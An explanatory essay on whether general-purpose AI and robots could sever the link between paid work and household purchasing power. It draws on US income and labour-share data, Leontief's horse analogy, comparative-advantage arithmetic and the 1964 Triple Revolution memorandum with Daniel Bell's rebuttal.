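# Jobs, Income and General-Purpose Machines: Could AI and Robots Break the Link Between Employment and Purchasing Power?

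## How jobs distribute purchasing power

In a market economy, most households get their purchasing power, meaning what their income can buy at current prices, from paid work. Employers pay wages for workers' time, and workers' households use those wages to buy a share of what everyone else produces. In 1964, *The Triple Revolution*, a memorandum by a group of American academics and activists, called this arrangement the "income-through-jobs link", or jobs-income link for short. The group feared that machines would break the link, and advances in artificial intelligence and robotics have revived that fear.

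Much of the argument depends on the difference between special-purpose and general-purpose machines. A special-purpose machine does one task, or a narrow set of tasks, and leaves the rest to people. A dishwasher, for example, washes the plates, but someone still has to cook, serve the food and load the machine. A general-purpose machine is a robot or AI system that its owner can use for most tasks a person can do, including newly created ones. An example would be a robot that could run the whole kitchen and also do whatever job the cook found next.

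People who expect the link to break often propose paying households directly. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test and no work requirement. A negative income tax (NIT) pays the most to people with no other income and less as their other income rises. With suitable taxes, the two schemes can leave a household with the same amount of money.

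### The circuit of wages and spending

Firms pay wages to households, which spend most of the money on things that firms sell, and firms use that revenue to meet the next payroll. A wage is therefore both a cost to the firm that pays it and a large part of the money that other firms' customers can spend. Economists use the term effective demand for spending that people are both willing and able to make, so a hungry person with no money adds nothing to it.

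Households save some of their income, pay some in tax and spend some on imports, so only part of it returns to domestic firms through household spending. Money also enters this loop between wages and spending when firms invest, when governments buy things or pay pensions, and when foreigners buy exports. US households save a small share of their income. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026), put saving at 4.1 per cent of disposable income, which is income after personal taxes.

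According to the bureau's *Personal Income and Outlays, January 2026* (2026), Americans had $23.5 trillion of disposable income that month, at an annual rate, and spent $21.5 trillion of it on consumer goods and services. Employers spent $16.1 trillion on pay and benefits, also at an annual rate. Even before tax, pay would not have covered what households bought, so some of the money had to come from other sources.

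### Where household income comes from

The same January accounts break personal income down by source:

| Source of US personal income, January 2026 | Trillions of dollars, annual rate | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay and benefits | 16.14 | 60.5% |
| Income of self-employed people and partners | 2.12 | 7.9% |
| Rent | 1.11 | 4.2% |
| Interest and dividends | 4.31 | 16.1% |
| Transfers, nearly all from government | 5.11 | 19.1% |
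| Less contributions to government social insurance | −2.09 | −7.8% |
| Total | 26.70 | 100% |

Work is by far the largest source of personal income, but wages and salaries make up only half of the total. About another tenth, also included in the first row of the table, is employers' contributions to pensions, health cover and social insurance, which workers cannot spend as cash. The second row combines reward for work with return on property, since a plumber's profit pays for both the plumber's hours and the van. *Personal Income*, a page in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, defines personal income as returns on labour, land and capital used in current production, plus transfers, so it excludes rises in the price of shares people already own.

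Many people already live without a wage of their own. Children live mostly on their parents' earnings, a form of support within the household that these accounts do not record. Pensioners draw on Social Security, the federal pension and disability scheme, which paid out $1.62 trillion, and on Medicare, the health insurance scheme for older people, which paid $1.29 trillion. Medicaid, which covers medical care for people on low incomes, paid $1.05 trillion. Owners of enough property can live on rent, interest and dividends. People who have lost a job can claim unemployment insurance for a time, but it paid only $37 billion, or about 0.14 per cent of personal income.

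Transfers have kept growing and reached an annual rate of $5.2 trillion in September 2026, according to FRED's *Personal Current Transfer Receipts*, but they are not a ready replacement for wages. Medicare and Medicaid made up 46 per cent of all transfers in January, and they pay for medical treatment, so recipients cannot use them for rent. Many other transfers also depend on jobs. A retired worker's Social Security pension depends on past earnings, unemployment insurance depends on having lost a job, and the government raises most social insurance contributions from pay. If wages shrank, some of the funding for transfers would shrink too.

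### Measuring the labour share

The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work rather than to the owners of capital, land and other property. Statisticians calculate it in several ways, and the results differ enough to cause confusion.

The simplest way to measure workers' share of income is to divide employees' pay and benefits by all the income the economy generates. On this measure, the share was 49.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This is lower than the 60.5 per cent in the table because the denominator includes profits that companies keep and leaves out transfers, which move income around without adding to it.

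That calculation counts none of self-employed people's income as pay. Nobody can observe how much of a shopkeeper's income is a wage, so the US Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that self-employed people earn the same per hour as employees in the same sector and adds that amount to total pay. If a lawyer in solo practice makes $200 an hour in a sector where employees earn $50, the bureau would count only $50 as labour income, although most people would say that the lawyer worked for all of it. The bureau's headline measure also covers only businesses outside farming, about 76 per cent of the economy, so it excludes government, charities and owner-occupied housing.

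The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in August, estimated this labour share at 52.9 per cent for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The bureau later revised the figure to 52.8 per cent (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The share had been 63.9 per cent in early 2000, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026). The level depends on the definition, but both measures are at or near record lows.

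### Who owns the alternative

If wages distributed less of the national income, property would distribute more of it, and far fewer people have much property than have a job. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) give a reason for this in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. Each person has only one brain, and skills differ within a fairly narrow range, but people can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children.

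They support this with Gini coefficients, which run from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. For the United States, the coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The income figure includes income from property, so it only roughly measures pay inequality, but it is still far below the figure for shares.

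Federal Reserve data point the same way. The richest 1 per cent of households held 31.7 per cent of US wealth in the third quarter of 2025, CBS News reported, the highest share since the Federal Reserve began tracking it in 1989. That was about $55 trillion, roughly what the bottom 90 per cent owned between them. Three years of stock market gains were the main cause of the recent increase, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026). At the other end, the poorer half of households held 1.1 per cent of company shares and mutual funds in early 2026, as FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* shows. (The Federal Reserve counts pension entitlements separately, so this leaves out shares inside workplace pension plans.)

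In January, Americans received dividends at an annual rate of $2.3 trillion. If dividends followed shareholdings, the poorer half of the country would get roughly $25 billion of that, or about $150 per person per year. Average disposable income was about $68,500 per person. Even if dividends quadrupled, most households in the poorer half would gain little.

### Three meanings of a broken link

People who say that AI could break the link between jobs and income may mean that fewer people will have jobs, that people will keep their jobs but earn less, or only that pay will make up a smaller share of national income. The last can happen even while everyone's pay rises.

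Suppose an economy has 100 workers and prices never change. The first column of numbers shows where it starts, and each of the others shows one way in which it might develop:

| | Start | Fewer jobs | Lower pay | Smaller share, higher pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People employed | 100 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Pay per worker | $60,000 | $60,000 | $45,000 | $75,000 |
| Total output | $10.0m | $10.0m | $10.0m | $15.0m |
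| Total pay | $6.0m | $4.2m | $4.5m | $7.5m |
| Income of owners | $4.0m | $5.8m | $5.5m | $7.5m |
| Labour share | 60% | 42% | 45% | 50% |

In the last column nobody has lost a job and every worker can buy a quarter more than before. The labour share has fallen all the same, because the owners' income has nearly doubled. The arithmetic is general. Write *w* for pay per worker, *L* for the number of workers and *Y* for output. Then

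labour share = *wL* / *Y* = *w* / (*Y*/*L*),

which is pay per worker divided by output per worker. The share falls whenever pay grows more slowly than output per worker, even if both are growing.

A falling labour share is therefore weak evidence of hardship. The share falls in all three cases above, and in one of them the workers are better off. A steady share does not rule out hardship either. If 20 of the 100 workers lost their jobs and the other 80 got a rise to $75,000, total pay would still be $6 million out of $10 million, or 60 per cent. Judging whether the link between jobs and purchasing power is breaking also requires figures on employment and pay.

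In the United States, the labour share fell slightly in 2025 even though real pay rose. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for businesses outside farming, hours worked rose 0.4 per cent and hourly pay rose 1.6 per cent after inflation, but output per hour rose faster, by 2.1 per cent. The contrast seemed sharper in the first quarter of 2026, when Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website Indeed, reported a record low labour share alongside real hourly pay 1.4 per cent higher than a year before. Those were preliminary estimates, and the government has since revised them.

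By the second quarter, hourly pay had risen 3.7 per cent in a year, but consumer prices had risen slightly more, so real pay was down 0.1 per cent, though hours worked were still rising. A fall that small is well within the range of later revisions, so it is safer to say that real pay had stalled than that it had fallen.

### Kinds of unemployment

Job loss itself has more than one cause, and a remedy that works for one can fail for another.

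Cyclical unemployment occurs when households and firms cut their spending, sales drop, and employers in most industries lay people off at about the same time. The workers' skills are as useful as they were the year before, but employers have too few customers. Governments and central banks respond by raising spending through lower interest rates, tax cuts or public works, and unemployment insurance supports people until their old kind of job comes back.

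Structural unemployment lasts longer because the work employers will pay for does not match what the unemployed can offer. For example, a town's mine might close while hospitals two hundred miles away cannot find nurses. More spending would do little for the miners and would mostly give the hospitals more reason to bid up nurses' pay. The usual remedies are retraining, help with moving, and wage subsidies, all of which assume that jobs are available.

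Technological unemployment arises when machines replace workers faster than new work for people appears. At first it often looks structural, meaning that workers' skills don't match the available jobs, and often it is. If a machine takes over a clerk's tasks while other employers are short of electricians, the clerk can solve the problem by retraining as an electrician. But if too little new work appears, or machines take the new work too, retraining mainly changes who gets the remaining jobs, and everyone else needs another source of income. UBI and its alternatives are proposals for this harder case. They would be an odd response to an ordinary recession, and they would ease the hardship of a skills mismatch without fixing the mismatch.

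When a layoff happens, it can be hard to tell whether it reflects a slump or a mismatch between workers and jobs. Vacancies can help distinguish the two, since they tend to become scarce nearly everywhere in a slump but remain unfilled despite unemployment in a mismatch. The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it leaves out those who have given up. Capable machines also might not raise it much. Growiec and colleagues point out that some people may be willing to work at any wage, in which case competition from machines would lower their pay but leave them employed.

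## The argument that general-purpose machines differ from earlier tools

Machines have been taking over paid tasks for more than two centuries, and most adults still earn a living by working. Farming employed 41 per cent of American workers in 1900 and 2 per cent in 2000, mostly because of new technology. Yet the share of the population in paid work rose over the century, as the labour economist David Autor points out in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015). Anyone who expects AI and robots to have a different effect has to say what sets them apart. The usual answer is that earlier machines were special-purpose and the coming ones could be general-purpose. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

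1. A special-purpose machine does some tasks and leaves gaps around them that only people can fill.
2. The machine makes goods cheaper, so customers have money left to spend on other things.
3. Making those other things involves new tasks, and employers hire people for most of them because no machine can do them yet.
4. A general-purpose machine can fill the gaps, and it can also do new tasks as they appear.
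5. Once it does both for less than a person can live on, employers who want more output get more machines instead of hiring.
6. Most households have little income apart from pay, so they lose purchasing power even while output grows.

Steps 1 to 3 describe the past, and few economists would disagree with them. The dispute is about whether machines will ever fit the description in steps 4 and 5, and whether households would lose purchasing power if they did.

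### Why earlier machines left people with work

Autor argues that when a machine takes over part of a job, the tasks it cannot do generally become more valuable. He illustrates this with the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. In the model, one failed step ruins the whole product. It is named after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger.

Suppose a product takes ten steps to make, and a careful worker can raise the success rate of the last step from 80 to 90 per cent. If each of the other nine steps works 80 per cent of the time, all nine work only 13 per cent of the time (0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13), so the worker's care saves about 1.3 products in every hundred. If machines bring those nine steps up to 99 per cent each, the same care saves 9.1 products, about seven times as many, even though the worker's skill hasn't changed.

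Cash machines had a similar effect on bank tellers. Between 1988 and 2004 the number of tellers in an average American branch fell by more than a third. But branches had become cheaper to run and the government was deregulating banks, so banks increased the number of urban branches by over 40 per cent. Tellers spent less time counting notes and more time selling loans and credit cards. The total number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010, although they became a smaller share of the workforce.

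Other new jobs have little to do with the machine. Cars put blacksmiths and stable hands out of work, but in the 1920s roadside motels and fast-food restaurants grew up to serve motorists. As people get richer, they also buy more restaurant meals and haircuts. Individual workers may still lose. Autor gives the example of a labourer who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator, and says this worker's pay will probably fall.

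### Machines that could take the new work too

In 1965 the economist Robert Heilbroner warned that as machines duplicated more and more tasks, "it is human labor itself" that would gradually become redundant (quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety*, 2013). People had moved on to new tasks before, but the AI researcher Nils Nilsson argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984) that AI could also do the work it created.

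Nilsson expected AI to reduce the need for human toil drastically, and he looked forward to it. He thought most people would rather spend their time on something other than their present jobs. He attributed their fear of automation to an economic cause and a psychological one. The economic cause is that people who lose their jobs also lose their pay.

Nilsson wrote in a later article, quoted by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson in *The Turing Trap* (2022), that real human-level AI would necessarily be able to do most of the tasks people do for pay. This makes step 4 close to a definition, because a machine that could not do most new tasks would not count as general-purpose. That leaves open whether anyone can build such a machine and what it would cost to run.

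### Leontief's horses

The best-known version of the argument is about horses. In December 1966 Wassily Leontief, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote in The New York Review of Books about a report by a US government commission on automation. The commission had concluded that technology eliminates jobs but not work. Leontief thought it had avoided the hard question, and he asked readers to consider what had happened to horses.

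The number of horses in the United States peaked at about 20 million in 1910. Horses were doing well by the measures economists use for people. Output of oats per horse was growing, and a farm animal's working year fell from 1,846 hours in 1890 to 1,638 in 1920. Then cars, lorries and tractors replaced them, slowly at first and later very fast. Only three million were left by 1960, according to Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee in an essay that Brad DeLong excerpted in *Must-Read* (2015).

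Leontief imagined a 1907 commission on the future of horses. Its staff would have extrapolated past growth in jobs and oats and calculated how much extra demand would keep a growing herd employed. Ten years later, if horses could have voted, the government would have tried tax cuts and higher spending. Neither would have saved their jobs, because customers with more money would have bought more lorries and tractors. Race tracks did employ more horses than ever, but far too few to replace the work lost on farms and in haulage.

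Leontief added that "horses who happened to own stocks and bonds" would have prospered long after losing their jobs. He saw the real issue as how national income is divided between hired workers and owners of capital. He did not think society would let people fare as horses had, because in a rich democracy votes increasingly decide who gets what.

In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) compared the productivity of farm horses with that of the tractors that replaced them. Output per horse rose because each year's harvest was divided by fewer horses, while output per tractor fell as tractors multiplied, although they were plainly becoming the better buy. Calls per telephone operator likewise rise as automatic switchboards spread, and grow without limit as the number of operators approaches zero. High output per worker can therefore be a sign that employers hardly need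 workers.

Leontief also doubted that workers could save their jobs by accepting lower pay. He thought a drastic general pay cut would delay the adoption of labour-saving machines for a while, but the machines would keep improving, and in many operations "even dirt-cheap labor" could not compete with them. In a 1983 newsletter article, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, he compared cutting pay to feeding horses less oats, which would not have persuaded a farmer to put off buying a tractor. He added that replacing horses caused no political problem because horses don't vote.

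People can also own the machines, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out. In 1982 Leontief described how this worked for a prosperous farming family in Iowa. Mechanisation had cut the family's hours, and perhaps the part of its income that counted as wages, but the family owned the equipment and lived much better than before. Conversable Economist objects that about 90 per cent of that family's neighbours had left farming. Mechanisation went smoothly for those who ended up owning the farms, but most people today own very little of the equivalent capital, as the figures on shareholding show.

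### The fallacy that the amount of work is fixed

Economists often answer fears about automation by arguing that people's wants grow with their incomes, and new wants mean new work. They say the fears rest on the fallacy that there is a fixed amount of work, so every task a machine takes leaves less for people.

Heilbroner had this argument in the 1960s with Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research. In *The Shape of Automation*, Simon forecast that average family income would reach $28,000, in 1966 dollars, soon after 2000. In a review quoted in Technology Job Is No Excuse's *Automation Anxiety* (2013), Heilbroner projected the same 3 per cent growth to $224,000 in 2066 and suggested that demand would have hit a ceiling by then, if not much sooner. Simon replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that people, given a little warning, would find reasonable ways to spend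 the money. He wrote that the economic problems of his own generation and the next were "problems of scarcity, not of intolerable abundance".

The evidence so far favours Simon in that exchange. Autor calculates that an average American worker in 2015 could have matched the income of an average worker in 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year, but very few people chose to. Brynjolfsson reports that 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

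The argument about general-purpose machines does not depend on the amount of work being fixed. Even if people's wants are unlimited, someone or something has to do the extra work, and if machines can do it more cheaply, the extra spending pays for machines. Demand for haulage kept growing after 1910, but engines met it instead of horses. Leontief confused the issue in 1983 by remarking that people cannot eat or wear much more than they already do. He added that they would buy more services instead, and that machines were taking over service work as well. Only the claim about machines matters to his case.

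### Comparative advantage and the price of a machine-hour

Simon gave another reply in a 1960 essay, which Langlois (2002) discusses in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. He argued that people would keep the work in which they had a comparative advantage. People have a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other output to do it than machines would, even if machines are better at every task. He thought people's greatest advantage lay in their flexible, general-purpose problem-solving, their adaptable senses and hands, and their ability to walk over rough ground.

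In Simon's picture, the person was the general-purpose machine. Langlois expected that to last even if AI improved, because it would still make economic sense to build machines for well-defined tasks and leave the ambiguous ones to people. A cheap general-purpose machine would undo this division of labour, but it would not abolish comparative advantage, which can exist even when machines are better at everything.

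Suppose that in an hour a machine can cook 50 meals or repair 50 appliances, while a person can cook 5 meals or repair 1 appliance. If the person cooks for an hour, the machine saves six minutes, enough time to repair 5 appliances that would take the person five hours. As long as machine time is scarce, someone can gain by hiring the person to cook.

The person has a job, but the machine limits what it pays. A human hour in the kitchen does the work of a tenth of a machine-hour, so no employer will pay more for it than a tenth of what a machine-hour costs. If people and machines both cook and employers compete for staff, the wage will settle at that limit. The table leaves out ingredients and other costs, and adds a room that rents for $20 a day:

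| | Machine costs $100 an hour | Machine costs $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a meal | $2.00 | $0.10 |
| Highest possible human wage, per hour | $10.00 | $0.50 |
| Meals that an hour's pay buys | 5 | 5 |
| Hours of work to pay a day's rent | 2 | 40 |

The wage falls by 95 per cent and the cook can still buy five meals with an hour's pay, because meals have become cheaper at the same rate. The loss falls on whatever machines do not make plentiful, such as land and energy. In the second column a day's rent costs more hours of work than there are in a day. Real meals also take land and energy to produce, so they would not become as cheap as the table suggests. (The economist Pascual Restrepo finds a similar limit on wages in a full model of an economy with very capable AI.)

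Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that people could do something useful, but not that they could live on the pay. It may not even guarantee them a job. If supervising the cook and providing a place at the stove cost more than 50 cents an hour, nobody will hire the cook at any wage. A minimum wage above 50 cents would also keep the cook from being hired.

Simon also had an algebraic reason for optimism, which Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) sets out. Imagine an economy with a single good, which people can either consume or use as capital. Making one unit takes *a* hours of labour and *b* units of capital. If the wage is *w*, the interest rate is *r* and the good sells for 1, competition makes cost equal price:

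*wa* + (1 + *r*)*b* = 1

Let *a* and *b* both be 0.5 and the interest rate 10 per cent. The wage is then 0.90. If better technology cuts *b* to 0.45 and the interest rate stays the same, the wage rises to 1.01. Saving labour would raise it too. Simon thought technology could lower wages only if a new method needed so much more capital that capital became scarce and interest rates rose sharply.

A machine that works without people could raise the interest rate and so lower wages. Suppose a new method uses no labour and 0.8 units of capital. At 10 per cent interest it costs 0.88 to make something that sells for 1, so producers borrow to expand until the interest rate reaches 25 per cent and the profit disappears. At that rate, firms using the original method can afford to pay workers only 0.75 an hour. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real weakness in the argument. The economist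 Ben Moll wrote in a comment on the post that he, Restrepo and Lukasz Rachel had overturned the result by dropping the assumption that savers will supply any amount of capital at the same interest rate.

### Knowledge that nobody can write down

Autor argued in 2015 that what machines can do is limited because a programmer has to understand a task well enough to write out the steps, and people cannot explain how they do many things they find easy. He calls this Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that we know more than we can tell. Autor's examples were breaking an egg over the edge of a bowl, identifying a bird from a glimpse, writing a persuasive paragraph and developing a hypothesis about something poorly understood.

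Autor thought engineers could get round the problem by simplifying the surroundings. Robots fit windscreens in car factories, where every car arrives in the same position, but repair firms send a technician because removing a broken windscreen takes more adaptability than robots had at the time.

Autor also saw machine learning as a way past this obstacle. Engineers give the machine many examples and let it infer the rules. No programmer can define a chair well enough to include the ones without backs and exclude small tables, but a program trained on enough labelled pictures may learn to tell them apart. In 2015 Autor found the results inconsistent, and he did not expect the vast majority of tasks to be automated soon.

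Machine learning has since removed much of this obstacle. AI systems can now do three of the four things on Autor's list. The exception is breaking an egg, which requires robot hands, and these have improved more slowly than software. Autor's view has also changed. In 2024, he wrote in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* that AI could depart from a script, improvise from experience and exercise the kind of judgement that had belonged to elite experts.

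In *These are the jobs robots can't do* (2019), DeLong argued that robots would not seriously threaten employment within two generations because learning systems would only ever work in restricted domains. Today's language models write software, draft legal documents and answer medical questions, so that reason no longer holds for desk work. His forecast could still turn out to be right for other reasons, such as the cost of robots.

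### Work that customers want a person to do

This argument does not apply to work that customers value because a person does it. The wage limit in the kitchen example assumes that diners do not care who cooks. If some want a human chef, a machine cannot undercut the chef, however good its food is. Brynjolfsson and McAfee argue that people are deeply social and that human contact is often central to what a customer is buying. DeLong thought that the survival of a wage-earning middle class would come to depend on "enormous demand for human connection".

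If machines did everything except human service, pay would make up roughly the fraction of all spending that went on that service. To keep labour's share of income near its present level of about half, people would have to spend about half of all income on each other's company and attention. Workers could still be paid well from a smaller fraction if machines made the economy much bigger, since a tenth of an economy ten times the present size would equal all of today's output. Even then, the customers would mostly be people who owned machines or received some other income.

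Workers leaving other jobs would also compete for this work, much of which needs little training. Autor describes a mild case in the United States, where pay in jobs such as cleaning, catering and personal care rose in the tight labour market of the 1990s. After 2000, employment in these jobs grew faster and their pay fell. Autor's "strong hunch" was that people who could no longer find middle-skilled work had moved into them. In Leontief's harsher precedent, the race track, spectators kept paying to see real horses, but there was never enough racing to employ 20 million of them.

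### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson accepts that human-like machines could push wages down, but he thinks engineers and firms can choose what kind of machines to build. He distinguishes automation, in which a machine does what people already do, from augmentation, in which one lets people do things they could not do before. Jet engines let a pilot fly far more passenger-miles in an hour, and air travel grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. He thinks augmentation mattered more than automation over most of the past two centuries, and points out that median hourly pay has risen more than tenfold since 1820.

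He also argues that augmentation creates more value. He imagines that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had built machines to do every job in ancient Greece. Herding, weaving, pottery and bloodletting would have been automated, and the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but they would still have lacked modern medicine and everything else not yet invented. The argument holds for machines that can do only a fixed list of tasks. A general-purpose machine could take on new tasks, perhaps including invention, so the Greeks' living standards might have risen.

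The two categories are also hard to separate. In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal (2023) replies to Brynjolfsson that automating a task can improve the prospects of many workers. For example, a program that takes over some of a doctor's judgement might let a nurse treat more patients. Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, hopes for something similar in medicine, law, software and teaching, though he calls it "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible". Such gains depend on the job still needing a human worker, such as the nurse.

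Brynjolfsson's title refers partly to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its answers from a person's. The trap in the title is political. Workers whom employers need can insist on a share of what they produce, partly because nobody else can own the knowledge in their heads. When that knowledge moves into software, a company can own it. Brynjolfsson says a fully automated economy could still share its output widely, but people who lived on that share would have little power to stop someone from taking it away. Leontief relied on votes to protect people from the fate of horses. Brynjolfsson worries that concentrated wealth tends to bring concentrated political power, which would weaken those votes. A basic income could be taken away in the same way.

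### A conditional without a date

The argument supports the conclusion that people without property cannot count on wages for their purchasing power if there are enough machines that can do nearly all tasks, including new ones, for less than people need to live on. The exception is work for which customers insist on a human being. The objections narrow this conclusion without refuting it, mainly by adding that exception and by showing that people might keep jobs at very low pay.

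This kind of reasoning cannot establish whether or when the condition will hold. That depends on what machines can do, what they cost and how quickly firms can build and install them. In 1983, Leontief called it "a simple fact" that fewer people would be needed. US unemployment was then above 10 per cent, but Conversable Economist points out that it later spent long periods at 5.5 per cent or lower. The blog concludes that Leontief was wrong about steadily rising unemployment but right that incomes would become more unequal.

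The long record of machines creating jobs does not prove that they will continue to do so. During the nineteenth century the telegraph replaced the Pony Express and railways replaced the stagecoach, yet the number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. The internal combustion engine then replaced most of them.

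## The 1964 Triple Revolution memorandum and how its forecast fared

The argument about general-purpose machines does not specify when the link between jobs and incomes would break, but one group of its supporters came close to giving a date. On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that the link was already breaking. The committee expected this to force radical public measures "in the very near future". More than sixty years later, its forecast can be compared with what happened.

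### The committee and the White House reply

Twenty-six people signed the letter, and the printed version of the memorandum listed nine more supporters. W. H. Ferry organised the project. He was vice-president of the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, a think tank in Santa Barbara, and drew heavily on the ideas of Robert Theobald, a consulting economist who also signed.

Few of the other signatories were economists. The group included the chemist Linus Pauling, the publisher of Scientific American, the student activists Tom Hayden and Todd Gitlin, and James Boggs, who worked in a Detroit car factory. Michael Harrington had written *The Other America*, a well-known book on poverty, and Bayard Rustin had organised the 1963 civil rights March on Washington. The economists included Robert Heilbroner, who argued with Herbert Simon about automation, and Gunnar Myrdal, who added that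 he agreed broadly, "though not entirely so".

The three revolutions of the title were in production, weapons and human rights. Nuclear weapons had made it impossible to win a major war, and people everywhere were demanding full rights. The committee gave most of its attention to production, but it thought the three were connected. Black Americans were demanding jobs just as machines were making jobs scarce, so the committee called promises of employment "a cruel and dangerous hoax". Military and space spending, which directly employed 6 to 8 million people, was hiding the shortage of jobs. The government had begun to cut that spending.

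Lee White, a lawyer on the president's staff, replied on 6 April. He listed what Johnson was already doing about poverty and unemployment, promised the committee's ideas "thoughtful consideration", and mentioned that the president had asked Congress to set up a commission on technological change. Two years later that commission rejected most of the committee's analysis.

### From cybernation to a right to an income

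The committee called the new kind of production cybernation, meaning computers joined to self-regulating machines. Theobald (1964), in *Cybernation and Human Rights*, distinguished it from ordinary automation. An automated line could turn a block of metal into a finished engine block with nobody touching it, but it could do nothing else. A computer could direct machines to do many different things, so Theobald expected cybernation to displace far more people. This is an early version of the distinction between special-purpose and general-purpose machines.

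The committee argued that American policy since the Employment Act of 1946 had assumed that anyone who wanted a job could find one and live decently on the pay. In its view, this had worked while people and machines competed for work on fairly equal terms. But it expected cybernated machines to produce almost unlimited output with less and less labour, leaving the people they displaced to live on small payments from unemployment insurance, Social Security and welfare. Separately, the committee thought that these people's lack of money was holding back production.

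On this view, the country could already make enough and now had to decide how to share it. The committee wrote that "wealth produced by machines rather than by men is still wealth", and that society should guarantee every individual and family "an adequate income as a matter of right". The guarantee would replace the existing patchwork of benefits. Theobald wanted to put it in the Constitution so that no court or agency could suspend anyone's payments.

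### The evidence in 1964

The committee dated the first visible surge of cybernation to 1960. It noted that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963, well above the post-war average, and expected growth to speed up. Three years is a short period from which to infer a new era. The economy was also recovering from a recession that ended in February 1961, and output per hour often grows quickly in a recovery.

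Unemployment looked like stronger evidence. The official rate had been at or above 5.5 per cent so far in the 1960s, and was about 15 per cent for teenagers and 30 per cent for Black teenagers. The committee argued that true unemployment was higher, because the official count of about 4 million left out people who had stopped looking for work. It estimated that over 8 million people wanted jobs, but did not show how it reached that figure.

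Its most striking claim was that private industry had almost stopped creating jobs. Of 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962, it said, private industry had provided only about 200,000 "through its own efforts". Ben Seligman, a union research director who had signed the memorandum, gave the breakdown behind this figure in an article in Commentary. He took it from a government report and dated the period to 1957–63. The last column below applies his percentages to the total:

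| Source of new jobs outside farming | Share | Jobs, millions |
|---|---|---|
| Federal, state and local government | 46% | 2.0 |
| Government purchases from suppliers | 19% | 0.8 |
| Non-profit institutions | 16% | 0.7 |
| Private demand, part-time jobs | 14% | 0.6 |
| Private demand, full-time jobs | 5% | 0.2 |
| Total | 100% | 4.3 |

The committee's figure of 200,000, in the last row before the total, excludes part-time jobs and jobs at private companies that were filling government orders, such as those making aircraft for the air force. Counting both would raise private job growth to about 1.6 million. That was still weak growth for an economy of nearly 70 million jobs, but it does not show that private firms had stopped hiring. The breakdown also shows only where the demand for workers came from, so it cannot show whether machines or a lack of customers had limited job growth.

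### The transition programme and its dissenters

The committee expected the old system to disappear gradually, and it proposed nine measures for the transition. The government would train an extra 100,000 teachers a year, spend at least $2 billion a year on public works, and support building 700,000 to 1,000,000 cheap homes a year. It would also pay for public transport, coal-fired public power and new uses for old military bases. Higher taxes on excess profits would help redistribute income, and unions would organise the unemployed. The government would also use its licensing powers to control how fast cybernation spread.

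Much of this was a plan for creating jobs, even though the committee had called the promise of jobs a hoax. The plan was also small compared with the problem. The committee estimated that each $1 billion of public works would create 150,000 to 200,000 jobs, so $2 billion would employ at most 400,000 of the 8 million people it counted as jobless. It admitted that presenting such projects as a likely route to full employment would be "deceptive".

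A footnote records that Theobald and Boggs disagreed with this part of the memorandum. They held that machines would fill new openings for conventional work, while people would turn to new forms of "work" and "leisure". They therefore thought the transition programme suited the old economy of scarcity better than the coming one of abundance.

The argument about general-purpose machines depends on the claim in the footnote. The rest of the committee was inconsistent about whether machines would take the new work, since its call for a guaranteed income implied that they would and its proposal for public works implied that they would not.

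### Bell's attack

Daniel Bell, a sociologist at Columbia University, replied to the committee in his August 1965 New York Review of Books essay "The Bogey of Automation". He denied that automation was a break with earlier mechanisation and thought nobody could prove that technology was advancing faster than before. He blamed unemployment on slow economic growth.

Computers had changed much less than the committee supposed. Bell cited a Labor Department study of 36 large industries, which accounted for almost half of civilian employment. The study found no likelihood that 16 of them would use computers over the next decade, and in another six computers would be useful only in offices. Only the other 14 could use computers to control production, and eight of those, such as oil refining, were already highly mechanised.

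If machines were replacing people across the economy, output per hour should have been rising very fast. Bell found that it had grown by 2 per cent a year between 1909 and 1947 and by about 3 per cent a year since the war. Much of the improvement came from farming, where output per hour rose 5.7 per cent a year from 1947 to 1959 as surplus workers left for better-paid factory jobs. In manufacturing, where automation should have shown up most clearly, it had grown by an average of only 2.5 per cent a year since the war.

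Bell also described how computers had affected jobs in the federal government, one of their heaviest users. A survey of ten agencies with 1,325,000 employees found that computers had displaced 1,628 people, or about one in 800, over three years. The agencies moved 77 per cent of them to other jobs at the same level, and no more than 2 per cent, or about 33 people, lost their jobs.

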